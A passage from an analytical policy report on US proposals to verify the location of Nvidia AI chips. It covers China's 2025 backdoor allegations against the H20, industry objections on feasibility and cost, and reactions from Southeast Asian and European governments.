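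The greater threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC had opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023, and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many private companies became wary of them too. Geopolitechs noted that nobody had yet used the words "cybersecurity review" about Nvidia and thought the company had a decent chance of satisfying the regulator.

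### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia replied the same day. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by CTV News, that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Nvidia then published its blog post against kill switches. On 22 August, 德正 reports, Huang said the company had made it very clear to the Chinese side that the H20 has no security backdoor.

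The spokesperson's answer covers shutdown, which is a form of remote control, but is less clear about location. A chip that answers a landmark server's pings reveals roughly where it is without giving anyone access or control. The answer could therefore be true of a chip that someone could track with the right software on the host computer. Four months later, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software for its data-centre GPUs.

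### From questions to advice against buying

State media took up the accusation at once, with varying degrees of caution. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), a China Daily article of 2 August, quoted experts who approved of the summons but spoke of damage to Nvidia's business if the risks were "validated". Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that hardware backdoors could let someone switch the H20 off remotely, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. It also called the chip neither advanced nor environmentally friendly and advised Chinese buyers to avoid it.

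The authorities were already giving similar advice privately. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), published on 12 August, reported that officials had sent notices to various companies over the previous few weeks discouraging them from using the H20. Officials advised most strongly against using it for government or national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but if their dates are right, some notices went out around the day of the summons, when the CAC would hardly have had time to assess Nvidia's answer.

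In September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel their orders for a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. When journalists asked the foreign ministry about the report on 18 September, its spokesperson Lin Jian neither confirmed nor denied it and referred them to the "competent authorities", according to People's Daily Online's *China always opposes discriminatory practices against specific countries* (2025).

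In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The order covered all foreign AI chips, not only the H20, regardless of their security record.

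### The H200

Late in 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, provided that 25% of the revenue went to the US government. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes the resulting dispute in Congress, where the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee publicly advised the president against the sales.

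In January 2026, Chinese authorities asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders while Beijing considered making companies buy Chinese AI chips, according to a report by The Information cited in Income Magazine's *China cere companiilor de tehnologie să suspende comenzile pentru cipurile Nvidia H200*. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had said that same week that Chinese demand for the H200 was strong.

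The halt did not last, or at least did not cover everyone. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. She told CNBC that licensed H200s had reached China in the previous quarter but that Nvidia no longer shipped the H200 anywhere, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. Neither report gives a reason, so the end of the shipments is poor evidence of a Chinese ban. By then Trump was saying that Washington wanted to sell China only less advanced chips.

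### What Beijing has said about the American bill

The Chinese government has seldom commented on the Chip Security Act itself. In July 2026, the Senate was preparing to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a statement the Chinese embassy in Washington issued at the time, in which spokesperson Liu Chang rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the bill and accused the United States of turning trade and technology into weapons. The quoted passages do not mention location checks, backdoors or the security of Chinese users.

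Beijing fought much harder against the Match Act, one of the other two bills, which would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. According to TimesLIVE's *China criticises US chip equipment bill in run-up to Beijing talks* (2026), Chinese officials summoned US diplomats to complain about it, called American chip companies to a meeting at the Washington embassy and raised it before the Trump–Xi summit in May. Global Times' *China to closely follow progress of relevant legislation, carefully assess its impact* reports the commerce ministry's 25 April warning that the bill would disrupt the world economy, and its promise to protect Chinese companies. The difference in effort makes sense because Chinese chipmakers cannot easily replace the foreign equipment, whereas location checks would mostly affect chips that Chinese buyers get through smugglers.

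On 12 November 2026, the foreign ministry told Washington to stop inventing spy stories as an excuse for a technology blockade, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ泡沫】中國外交部：美方應停止編造所謂間諜敘事、為科技封鎖尋找借口* (2026). Five days later, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new US rules on renting chips abroad, according to The Business Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Nvidia had by then made its monitoring software a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, but neither ministry is reported to have mentioned it.

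On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (cloud providers that mainly rent out AI computing) outside the United States. Coverage of that decision, such as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, contains no official Chinese reaction. Beijing may still have responded, since a short remark at a press briefing could easily have gone unreported abroad.

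### Is there evidence of a backdoor?

The CAC's notice, the state-media commentary and the press coverage of the summons contain no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, such as suspicious firmware, unexplained network traffic or a chip that someone switched off remotely. The CAC may hold evidence that it has not released, and the legal articles that Geopolitechs quotes do not require it to release any. But China Daily's experts still treated the risk as unproven the day after the summons.

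Chinese engineers could have looked for some kinds of evidence fairly easily. They could have run an H20 server for a few weeks behind a firewall that records every outgoing message, then checked for traffic the owner could not explain. Chinese companies had plenty of H20s to test. A suspicious result would have been valuable propaganda, so the lack of one is some evidence that the H20 does not send such traffic.

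A clean result would not prove the chip safe, however, because a dormant function would send nothing until it received a command. To rule out such a function, an investigator would have to read the chip's firmware, whose source code Nvidia does not publish. The CAC therefore had a reasonable purpose in requesting documents, even without prior evidence. In the meantime, an owner can reduce the danger by blocking the server's access to outside networks.

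Of the two functions in the notice, tracking is the more plausible. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, on which researchers have tried rudimentary timing checks, so similar software might well work on it. But somebody would have to install that software on the host and connect it to landmark servers before it could track the chip. There is much less evidence for remote shutdown. American researchers and lawmakers had proposed future chips that lock themselves, and the CAC may have mistaken these proposals for descriptions of Nvidia's existing chips.

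### A real security concern

The wording of the summons and the advice that followed are partly what one would expect from a regulator worried about security. The state-security ministry had published its warning before the CAC acted, and officials directed their strongest advice at government and national-security users, whom a backdoor would harm most. They also had reason to suspect American intentions, because Foster wanted to stop smuggled chips from starting and, from August, there were reports of trackers hidden in server shipments.

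A government can avoid a supplier that a rival state could pressure without having proof of a backdoor. The United States shut Huawei out of its telephone networks on similar reasoning, without publishing such proof. Even if an H20 has no backdoor when it is sold, a later firmware update could add one.

The scope of the later measures fits poorly with a security worry about the H20. Such a worry might reasonably extend to the H200, which Nvidia also makes, but it does not explain why Yuyuan Tantian complained about the H20's speed and environmental record alongside the alleged backdoor. The timing fits poorly too, because Chinese companies had been buying the H20 for more than a year, but the CAC summoned Nvidia about two weeks after Washington allowed sales to resume.

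### Help for Chinese chipmakers

Beijing has an obvious interest in steering demand towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and its later measures do that. The reported rule for state-funded data centres excluded all foreign AI chips, and in January 2026 officials were considering compulsory purchases of Chinese ones. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in November 2026 that China's technological progress relies on its own innovation.

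American officials had given China another motive. Shortly before the summons, Lutnick and Bessent said that H20 sales would hold back Huawei. If they were right, China had good reason to discourage the sales. Geopolitechs reports that the remarks soured opinion on the chip.

Officials may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers even though China kept buying American chips. Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s to meet demand, the August guidance stopped short of a ban, and licensed H200s reached China in 2026. Chinese chipmakers probably could not supply everyone, so officials may have reserved sales to government bodies and state-funded projects for them while letting some private companies buy American chips. That would explain why officials' decisions looked inconsistent from one month to the next.

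This motive is also hard to separate from security. The Ministry of State Security recommended Chinese chips as protection against foreign backdoors, so one policy could serve both aims.

### Leverage over Washington

The CAC acted days after US and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm, Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia*. China again acted close to trade talks in September, when its commerce ministry opened two investigations into the American chip industry shortly before another round (Fortune, 2025). Beijing was also asking Washington to loosen its export controls as part of a trade deal, according to a Financial Times report relayed by dientuungdung.vn. A threat to Nvidia's Chinese sales could have helped Beijing in that negotiation, because Nvidia's executives had access to Trump and wanted to keep selling.

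But if Beijing meant the summons as leverage, it made little public use of it. When journalists asked the commerce ministry on 31 July how the summons would affect trade relations, its spokesperson said he had no information to offer, according to 黃 (2025), in *《駐京專電》國家網信辦約談英偉達，商務部：目前沒有可提供信息*. The ministry can be blunt when it wants something from Washington. In November 2026, days before Trump met Xi, it named the US rules, asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures.

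Refusing the H20 was also an odd way to seek better access to American chips. The restrictions continued after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in South Korea in late October 2025. Reuters reported the rule for state-funded data centres in November, and officials were still holding back H200 orders in January.

Support for domestic chipmakers explains more of China's conduct than security concerns or bargaining do, because the measures spread from one chip to all foreign chips and persisted after the trade truce. Security concerns explain why government users received the firmest advice. Bargaining may have influenced the date of the summons, but there is little sign that it determined what followed. These explanations are inferred from public actions, since no Chinese official has described how the CAC reached its decision.

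### How the tracking proposal came back

Whatever its motives, the CAC built its public case on American proposals. Geopolitechs calls this the most interesting part of the affair and says it set the case apart from earlier Chinese investigations. The Chip Security Act was only a bill, so it could not have required trackers in H20s that Nvidia had already delivered to China.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published about a week before the summons, proposed that US agencies explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The word "existing" suggested that some chips already had them, as Foster had claimed about Nvidia's products. The CAC could therefore quote Americans to argue that chips with these features were already in China.

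When chipmakers object that location checks are untested or would take years to design, the bill's supporters reply that today's chips can already do them without new hardware. That reply helps their case in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to distrust every recent Nvidia chip, including those that Nvidia sold lawfully and that no American regulator intended to track.

The more firmly Nvidia assures Chinese customers that nobody can access their chips remotely, the harder it becomes to tell Congress that it can locate chips reliably, and vice versa. Its easiest option is to limit tracking to optional software that Chinese customers need not install, which is close to the position it took in August 2025.

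China gained another way to discourage compliance on 13 April 2026, when it issued a decree against improper foreign measures that have effects outside their own territory. The decree lets China put those who promote or carry out such measures on a "malicious entity list" and opens the way to legal action against them. TimesLIVE presents it as a possible weapon against the Match Act. The decree's wording looks broad enough to cover a chipmaker that installed location checks in China on American orders, although Beijing has not publicly threatened to use it that way.

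## Are the industry's objections about feasibility and cost sound?

In its July 2025 summons, the CAC claimed that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking technology mature. Ten days earlier, on 21 July, seven American trade associations had written to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that nobody had properly tested it, and asked them to consider alternatives before voting on the Chip Security Act. One was the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which has Nvidia as a member. The others were the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association, CTIA (which represents the wireless industry), TechNet, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Technology Trade Regulation Alliance.

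The associations said that nobody had validated location checks at global scale or tested them against people trying to defeat them. They also said that many data centres have little or no internet connection, that tens of millions of chips and servers would need tracking, and that exporters would face steep costs and heavy reporting duties. They asked Congress to fund the enforcement agencies properly first, and to have NIST, the US standards agency, lead a study of feasibility and standards. They would accept a technology mandate only as a last resort.

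SIA (2026) followed with a shorter statement in early March. Its president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms, called the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven", and warned that they would damage trust in American chips abroad.

Nvidia, AMD and Intel neither openly opposed nor endorsed the bill, according to CSIS, which adds that they worried mainly about the strategic risk in markets that value sovereignty, not the technical cost. Feasibility and cost may therefore not be the industry's real reasons for objecting, but objections on those grounds could still be right.

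### Untested at scale

The associations' complaint about testing was stronger in July 2025 than it is now. CAIS Action Fund responds by citing working prototypes on Nvidia's H100, though Avellar and Grunewald call the version that researchers tried rudimentary.

Nvidia has since built its own location-verification software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that by December 2025 the company had been demonstrating it privately for some months. Customers install the software, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. It relies on the GPU's confidential-computing functions, which protect data while the chip is processing it. Nvidia expected to release it first on its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

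These accounts do not give the number of chips in each trial, the chips' distance from the servers or the share of wrong readings. They are good evidence that a GPU can take part in the exchange, but they do not answer the associations' question about reliability.

Google has run something similar on a larger scale. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in May 2025 that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips across its data centres for security, citing two people with direct knowledge of its operations. But Google controls those data centres, so it does not face an owner who wants to hide the chips.

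CBS News reports that Fleet Intelligence, the largest known deployment of Nvidia's technology, covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 30 November 2026. That is far more than a laboratory demonstration, but only about 0.5% of 20 million, the low end of the "tens of millions" of chips and servers that the associations said would need tracking. The tool was optional until that month, so most of its users had presumably chosen to install it, which smugglers would not have done.

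No public trial has tested a complete system against determined smugglers. One weakness is that someone with physical access might copy a chip's secret key. To address this, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but 100% was the best result, and a small test cannot show how often two chips among millions would look alike.

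The associations also warned that rushed features could introduce security flaws, and an incident in October 2026 supports that warning. The security firm Lava found a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, a widely used Nvidia tool for monitoring GPUs, that let an attacker crash the monitoring without logging in, according to The Vanguard USA. Nvidia fixed the flaw, but if an established tool can have one like it, a new location agent could too. However, data centres kept monitoring their GPUs despite the flaw, and Lava advised restricting who can reach the tool.

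### Testing before or after the law

CAIS Action Fund calls the demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. That criticism is fair, but it applies less to the request for a NIST review. NIST could do the review without a mandate by testing a few thousand chips on ordinary networks and hiring specialists to try to cheat the system. The advocates say such a review would take years. That is possible, since the associations proposed no time limit, but Congress could set one.

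CSET recommends that BIS at first let each responsible company choose its own method, so that industry can develop and evaluate several. BIS would decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. This would produce evidence from real use before the government committed to a design.

The bill's wording also weakens the claim that it demands the impossible. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House committee passed in March 2026, which requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Under this clause, the Commerce Department would have no clear authority to require a technique that did not work on that date. But the wording is vague, so companies and officials could argue for a long time about what is practicable.

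### What Nvidia reportedly said in private

In November 2026 Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could comply with the bill. According to Infobae's account of the interview, he said they had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. He added that they never put anything in writing and that he had not asked why Nvidia did not adopt tracking voluntarily.

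Foster is the only source for this account. Nvidia has not confirmed it and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster cosponsored the bill and has a reason to present the industry's position as insincere. Even if he remembers the conversation accurately, engineers who say they can do something may mean that they can write the software for new chips, which is easier than running a reliable system worldwide.

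Nvidia's public statements and actions are better evidence of feasibility. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". This doesn't mean the technology was ready, but Nvidia later developed it. SIA called the mechanisms "potentially infeasible" about three months after the press reported Nvidia's private demonstrations. SIA also represents other chipmakers, some of which may be further behind, but it did not make that argument in its statement.

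When the magazine asked Nvidia for comment in early October, the company replied in a statement that the diversion uncovered by authorities and the press was insignificant. This is an argument that tracking is unnecessary, whether or not it is feasible.

### Sites with no connection

An air-gapped data centre is deliberately kept off the internet, so its chips cannot respond to a remote server, however much the ping method improves. The associations also mentioned sites with intermittent connections, which are less of a problem because a check-in takes little time. A site that connects once a week could complete a weekly check-in.

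Supporters reply that the bill does not require a ping. Under the March 2026 text that Rehman quotes, a "chip security mechanism" can be physical, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. CAIS Action Fund says a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary could also certify that it has kept secure control of the chips. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to accept.

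This largely answers the claim that air-gapped sites cannot comply, but someone has to visit each site, and CSET found visits less cost-effective than pings. The associations wrote that "many" data centres are air-gapped but gave no number, so the total cost is hard to estimate.

Audits can also miss violations. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment in or out beforehand. BIS could require short-notice inspections of air-gapped sites. It would also need to know before export which sites are air-gapped, or a smuggler could claim that a chip isn't reporting because its site is air-gapped.

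Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a method that needs less outside contact. Neighbouring systems regularly check that the others are still present, so a thief would have to move the whole group. This might help an auditor at an air-gapped site see whether machines had been removed between visits, but it would miss a smuggler who moved them all, because it checks only that the machines are together.

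### False locations

The associations warned that bad actors could manipulate location checks, but they did not discuss compliant chips that appear to be in the wrong place. Other critics have raised both problems. CSIS reports that, according to critics, people can falsify location results with virtual private networks (VPNs), proxies or artificial delays, especially a state such as China that controls its own network infrastructure.

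VPNs and proxies make traffic seem to come from another computer, which defeats any method that relies on internet addresses. In October 2026, Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 GPUs at addresses registered to China, but cautioned that the hardware could be elsewhere, behind a proxy or VPN. A system that treated such a finding as proof could accuse an innocent owner.

A delay check does not use the chip's network address, and an indirect route only lengthens the delay. A chip that is in Malaysia may therefore fail the check if its network is congested, but the delay alone cannot show that it is in China. CSIS's criticism is strong against systems that rely on addresses or calculate a chip's most likely position, but much weaker against systems that use delay only to set a maximum distance.

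Network congestion still causes false alarms. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the delay from congestion varies with traffic, but a simple formula allows a fixed amount for it, so a busy network can push a legitimate reply over the threshold. The post suggests measuring two components of the delay separately.

The number of false alarms matters because nearly all chips are honest. Suppose that a system watches N chips, of which D have been diverted. It correctly flags a share s of the diverted chips and wrongly flags a share f of the others. Then

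share of flags that are correct = sD / (sD + f(N − D))

At the 0.5% diversion rate that Nvidia cited from court cases as a ceiling, 5,000 of every one million chips would be diverted. A system that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 4,000 correct flags and 9,950 wrong ones, so only 29% of its flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest, the wrong flags would fall to 995 and the correct share would rise to 80%. These error rates are illustrative assumptions, because the public accounts of the trials do not report any.

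Investigating false alarms would be somewhat easier than these figures suggest, because chips in the same building usually share a network route. The false alarms therefore tend to come in groups, and one explanation can clear hundreds of chips. The 9,950 false alarms would correspond to about 1,240 servers with eight GPUs each, possibly in only a few dozen buildings. Repeating the check on another day would eliminate some false alarms at almost no cost.

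False readings would therefore add expense without making the system unworkable, as long as a flag leads only to a question. They would be much more harmful if a flag automatically stopped a company's shipments or disabled its chips. Missing reports are harder for the verifier to interpret, since large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

### What it would cost

CSIS puts the technical cost at less than $1 million for the firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 trusted landmark servers, at $25,000 per server. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Both estimates put the software below $1 million, so the difference between them must come mainly from the landmark network.

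Even CSIS's highest figure, $13.5 million in the first year, is small for this industry. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI GPU costs more than $500 million with 5-nanometre manufacturing technology, and projects over $700 million for 3 nanometres and below. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, $13.5 million would buy about 270 to 380 chips.

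The $13.5 million covers only servers and software, so it is a minimum for a system of that size. CSIS also expects firms to pay for export compliance procedures, audits, incident response plans, and coordination among their legal, engineering and sales staff, but it gives no figure for these. They could well cost more than the servers, especially if a person has to investigate every false alarm. SIA could therefore be right that the whole programme would be costly, though its statement gave no estimate.

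The most systematic comparison comes from CSET. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that the team reviewed five kinds of checks: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

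The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of both methods and the number of diverted chips each would be expected to find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did in every scenario.

The simulation's ranking of the methods held under every combination of assumptions the team tried, which is strong evidence about which one to choose. It does not show that either method is worth its cost, since a system can be better value than inspections and still find few chips. The ranking also depends on how the simulation models the pings, and there are few field results to check that model against.

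CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also says the checks' shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter. CSET's *Export Controls* page recommends combining pings with a small number of physical inspections.

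So many chips are smuggled that even modest success would be valuable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that computing power equal to 660,000 H100s was smuggled to China through 2025. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. If ping checks led investigators to even a few thousand chips a year, those chips would be worth many times what CSIS estimates the servers would cost. Whether the checks would find that many depends on how well smugglers could evade them, which neither the associations nor the advocates have measured.

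### Six months or three years

The Senate bill of May 2025 gave the Commerce Department six months to require location verification. CSIS notes that major changes to a chip's design and manufacturing usually take two to three years from concept to validation, so the deadline would have been far too short if the bill required new chip designs.

Ping checks do not need new chip hardware. James Petrie, a Future of Life Institute researcher, drew on his experience as a firmware engineer at Intel when he told AI Frontiers, "I don't think it would be that much work" for Nvidia. Petrie advocates such controls, but Nvidia's own version also came as a software update.

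The landmark network may take longer to build than the software. CSIS notes that the trusted servers the bill assumes do not yet exist as a global system, and that building one would need international coordination. Nvidia already runs servers for its own location software, which makes the first stage easier, but using them creates a conflict of interest because Nvidia would be checking its own customers. CSET prefers that a BIS-certified third party operate the landmark and reporting servers, and that party would need time to build them.

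The March 2026 version allows up to a year, which is a more reasonable deadline than six months. Avellar and Grunewald chose the methods in their guide because they think regulators could implement them in about a year. Rehman complains that the deadline is now too long and blames industry pressure.

The associations also objected to tracking chips already in circulation. This objection has some merit, because older chips lack some of the security functions that Nvidia's software uses. But the clause Rehman quotes applies to a chip when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would seem not to cover a chip that stays with its present owner. That makes the rule cheaper to comply with, but the rule would not help find chips smuggled before it took effect.

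### Who has to report

The associations called the bill's notification and reporting duties burdensome for companies with export licences. The bill would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. CAIS Action Fund stresses that the location data would otherwise stay with the companies.

Requiring exporters to report only credible evidence answers the fear of continuous government monitoring better than the complaint about work, because a company must examine a suspicious reading before it can decide whether the evidence is credible. If regulators set the standard low, exporters will report every odd delay to protect themselves, and BIS, which already has few inspectors, will have to sort through the reports. If regulators set it high, a company that prefers not to know can find reasons not to report.

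The burden would also be hard to assign, because chips often change hands several times before they reach their users. A small distributor may have no way to contact a chip it sold two years ago. CSET proposes making one body (BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party) responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and reporting when it is elsewhere, even after several resales. That would relieve most exporters of the work, but the body would need an accurate register of every sale.

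### A chip in the right place

The associations also argued that location can be the wrong thing to check. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries or send staff abroad to use it, and the chips would all pass their location checks. For example, Tech Policy Press notes that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

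The objection about remote rental is correct, but it is not a reason to avoid tracking down smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act addresses the diversion of hardware, and lawmakers have proposed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the Commerce Department regulate remote rental, as The Standard reports. Some buyers might switch from smuggling to renting if location checks worked. Even then, they would be using data centres where a regulator could question the operator, which is harder to do in China.

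### The companies that sell tracking

In June 2026, six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technologies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. They argued that better verification would make chipmakers and customers more confident that their sales were legal. They expected this to bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to more markets, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, which relays an NBC News report.

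Support for the bill from companies that help businesses track goods across borders shows that the technology industry is not united against it. But a law that requires verification could bring these companies customers, so their support is not independent evidence that the checks work. Their experience is most relevant to chips in transit, which are switched off and cannot answer a ping. It has little bearing on how accurately a landmark server can locate a running GPU.

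The industry's economic argument deserves more attention than its technical one. Supporters of the bill say that verification would let American companies sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia with less risk that the chips would end up in China. That is plausible, since Washington announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asia in November 2026 partly because it was unsure who was using the chips there. SIA predicts instead that mandatory mechanisms would weaken foreign trust in American chips. The predictions rest on different assumptions about whether foreign buyers worry more about losing access to the chips or about letting an American company check the chips' location.

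## Do buyers and governments outside China object too?

The most detailed prediction of lost trust came from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association that represents 80 companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers. Mike Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, wrote *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* for DQIndia in March 2026, a week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the bill. He wrote that allies already had doubts about American technology, and that a tracking mandate would "create the impression" of growing government control over it. He predicted that Chinese companies would then sell their products as "tracking-free", and that buyers would have to choose between faster American systems and Chinese ones that they might think more private.

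Flynn calls the allies' existing doubts "unfounded" and accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location. His argument is therefore about what buyers will believe, whether or not the tracking harms them, and it could still be right because buyers act on their beliefs. But he names no government or company that has said it would refuse a tracked chip. His examples, none of which involves AI chips, are countries replacing American software, Chinese AI developers courting governments in poorer countries, and Chinese telecoms companies selling sensitive systems to US partners.

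Other forecasts also cite no sale lost over tracking. TechNet, one of the seven associations that wrote to Congress in 2025, warns that foreign governments could see remote checks as giving Washington "ongoing technical visibility" into systems in their countries. CSIS expects governments and firms in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to look for alternatives. Not all AI companies share ITI's position. Anthropic left ITI in September 2026 after the association urged Congress to drop the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills from the defence bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

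### What Singapore and Malaysia have said

Southeast Asia is a good place to look for objections because cloud companies there already need Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. New US rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said on 27 November that the government was "engaging" local businesses about the effects of the new controls. He could not confirm reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four countries in the region, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026). He did not mention tracking in his reported remarks.

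Two weeks earlier, Singaporean authorities had complained that they "received limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. One of the companies was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of moving Nvidia chips to China.

Malaysia wants more information too. It requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to take American ones out of the country, so officials have to control what leaves without good records of what arrived. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December. He has asked Washington for a list of the importers so that customs officers can check whether the equipment later leaves, according to The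 Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

Malaysia's government could want a list of importers, which would go to its own officials, and still dislike tracking by Fleet Intelligence, which sends its data to an American company. But Johari's reported remarks contain no complaint about sovereignty, and he wants information similar to what location checks are meant to reveal. His government had already told data centres to follow the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

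Both governments have more to lose from other parts of American policy. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, CNA reports, and the industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Unlike location checks, the new limits on remote access directly threaten that business, which may explain why tracking has attracted less attention. The two governments may also have objected privately.

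### Europe's fear of an off switch

European officials have expressed distrust of American technology, though of cloud services rather than chips. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a "tech sovereignty" package. Worry that dominant cloud providers could use a kill switch helped drive the proposal, according to Mint's *'Nobody Should Have A Kill Switch'*. In the proposal, the Commission notes that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market and warns that unilateral decisions by foreign actors could disrupt services.

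Eight days later, in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026), Flynn cited the EU's kill-switch fears as evidence that worries about American technology were "already very real". Some of those worries have led to action. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* that the European Parliament said it would replace Google with the French search engine Qwant as its default, and that the Netherlands blocked an American takeover of the company that runs its digital identity system.

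However, this distrust grew without any chip-tracking law, so we can't tell from it how much distrust such a law would add. European governments do not appear to have taken a public position on chip tracking itself. The EU's main stated fear is that someone abroad could stop a service, which applies more to kill switches and revocable licences than to check-ins. The Commission also seems to accept the purpose of the controls. Jahangir notes that two days before the Commission published the package, the EU signalled that it would align with Pax Silica, a US-led effort to coordinate semiconductor export controls against China.

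### Laws that could keep reports at home

Data-localisation laws require companies to store or process certain data within a country. TechNet argues that many countries already have strict rules and that a tracking mandate could lead foreign governments to pass more of these laws. It does not identify a law that would stop a chip from reporting back.

Whether a privacy law applies depends first on what the chip reports. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, protects information about identifiable people, which would not normally include the serial number of a processor in a company's server hall. Telemetry is more sensitive. Nvidia's software sends it to an Nvidia-run cloud service, which raises practical questions for European providers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Reports on workloads would be harder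 still to reconcile with privacy law if they described what a hospital or bank was computing. Flynn noted in March that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods".

A legal conflict could arise under the EU's proposed act, which would set four levels of assurance for cloud services that public authorities buy. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describe these levels. The last column of the table is an inference from the requirements for those levels.

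| Level | Main requirements | Could the provider's chips send basic check-ins to a US company? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data processing and storage on infrastructure in the EU | Probably, because a check-in contains no customer data |
| 2 | Independence from third countries and a transparent software supply chain | Possibly, if the provider discloses how the reporting software works |
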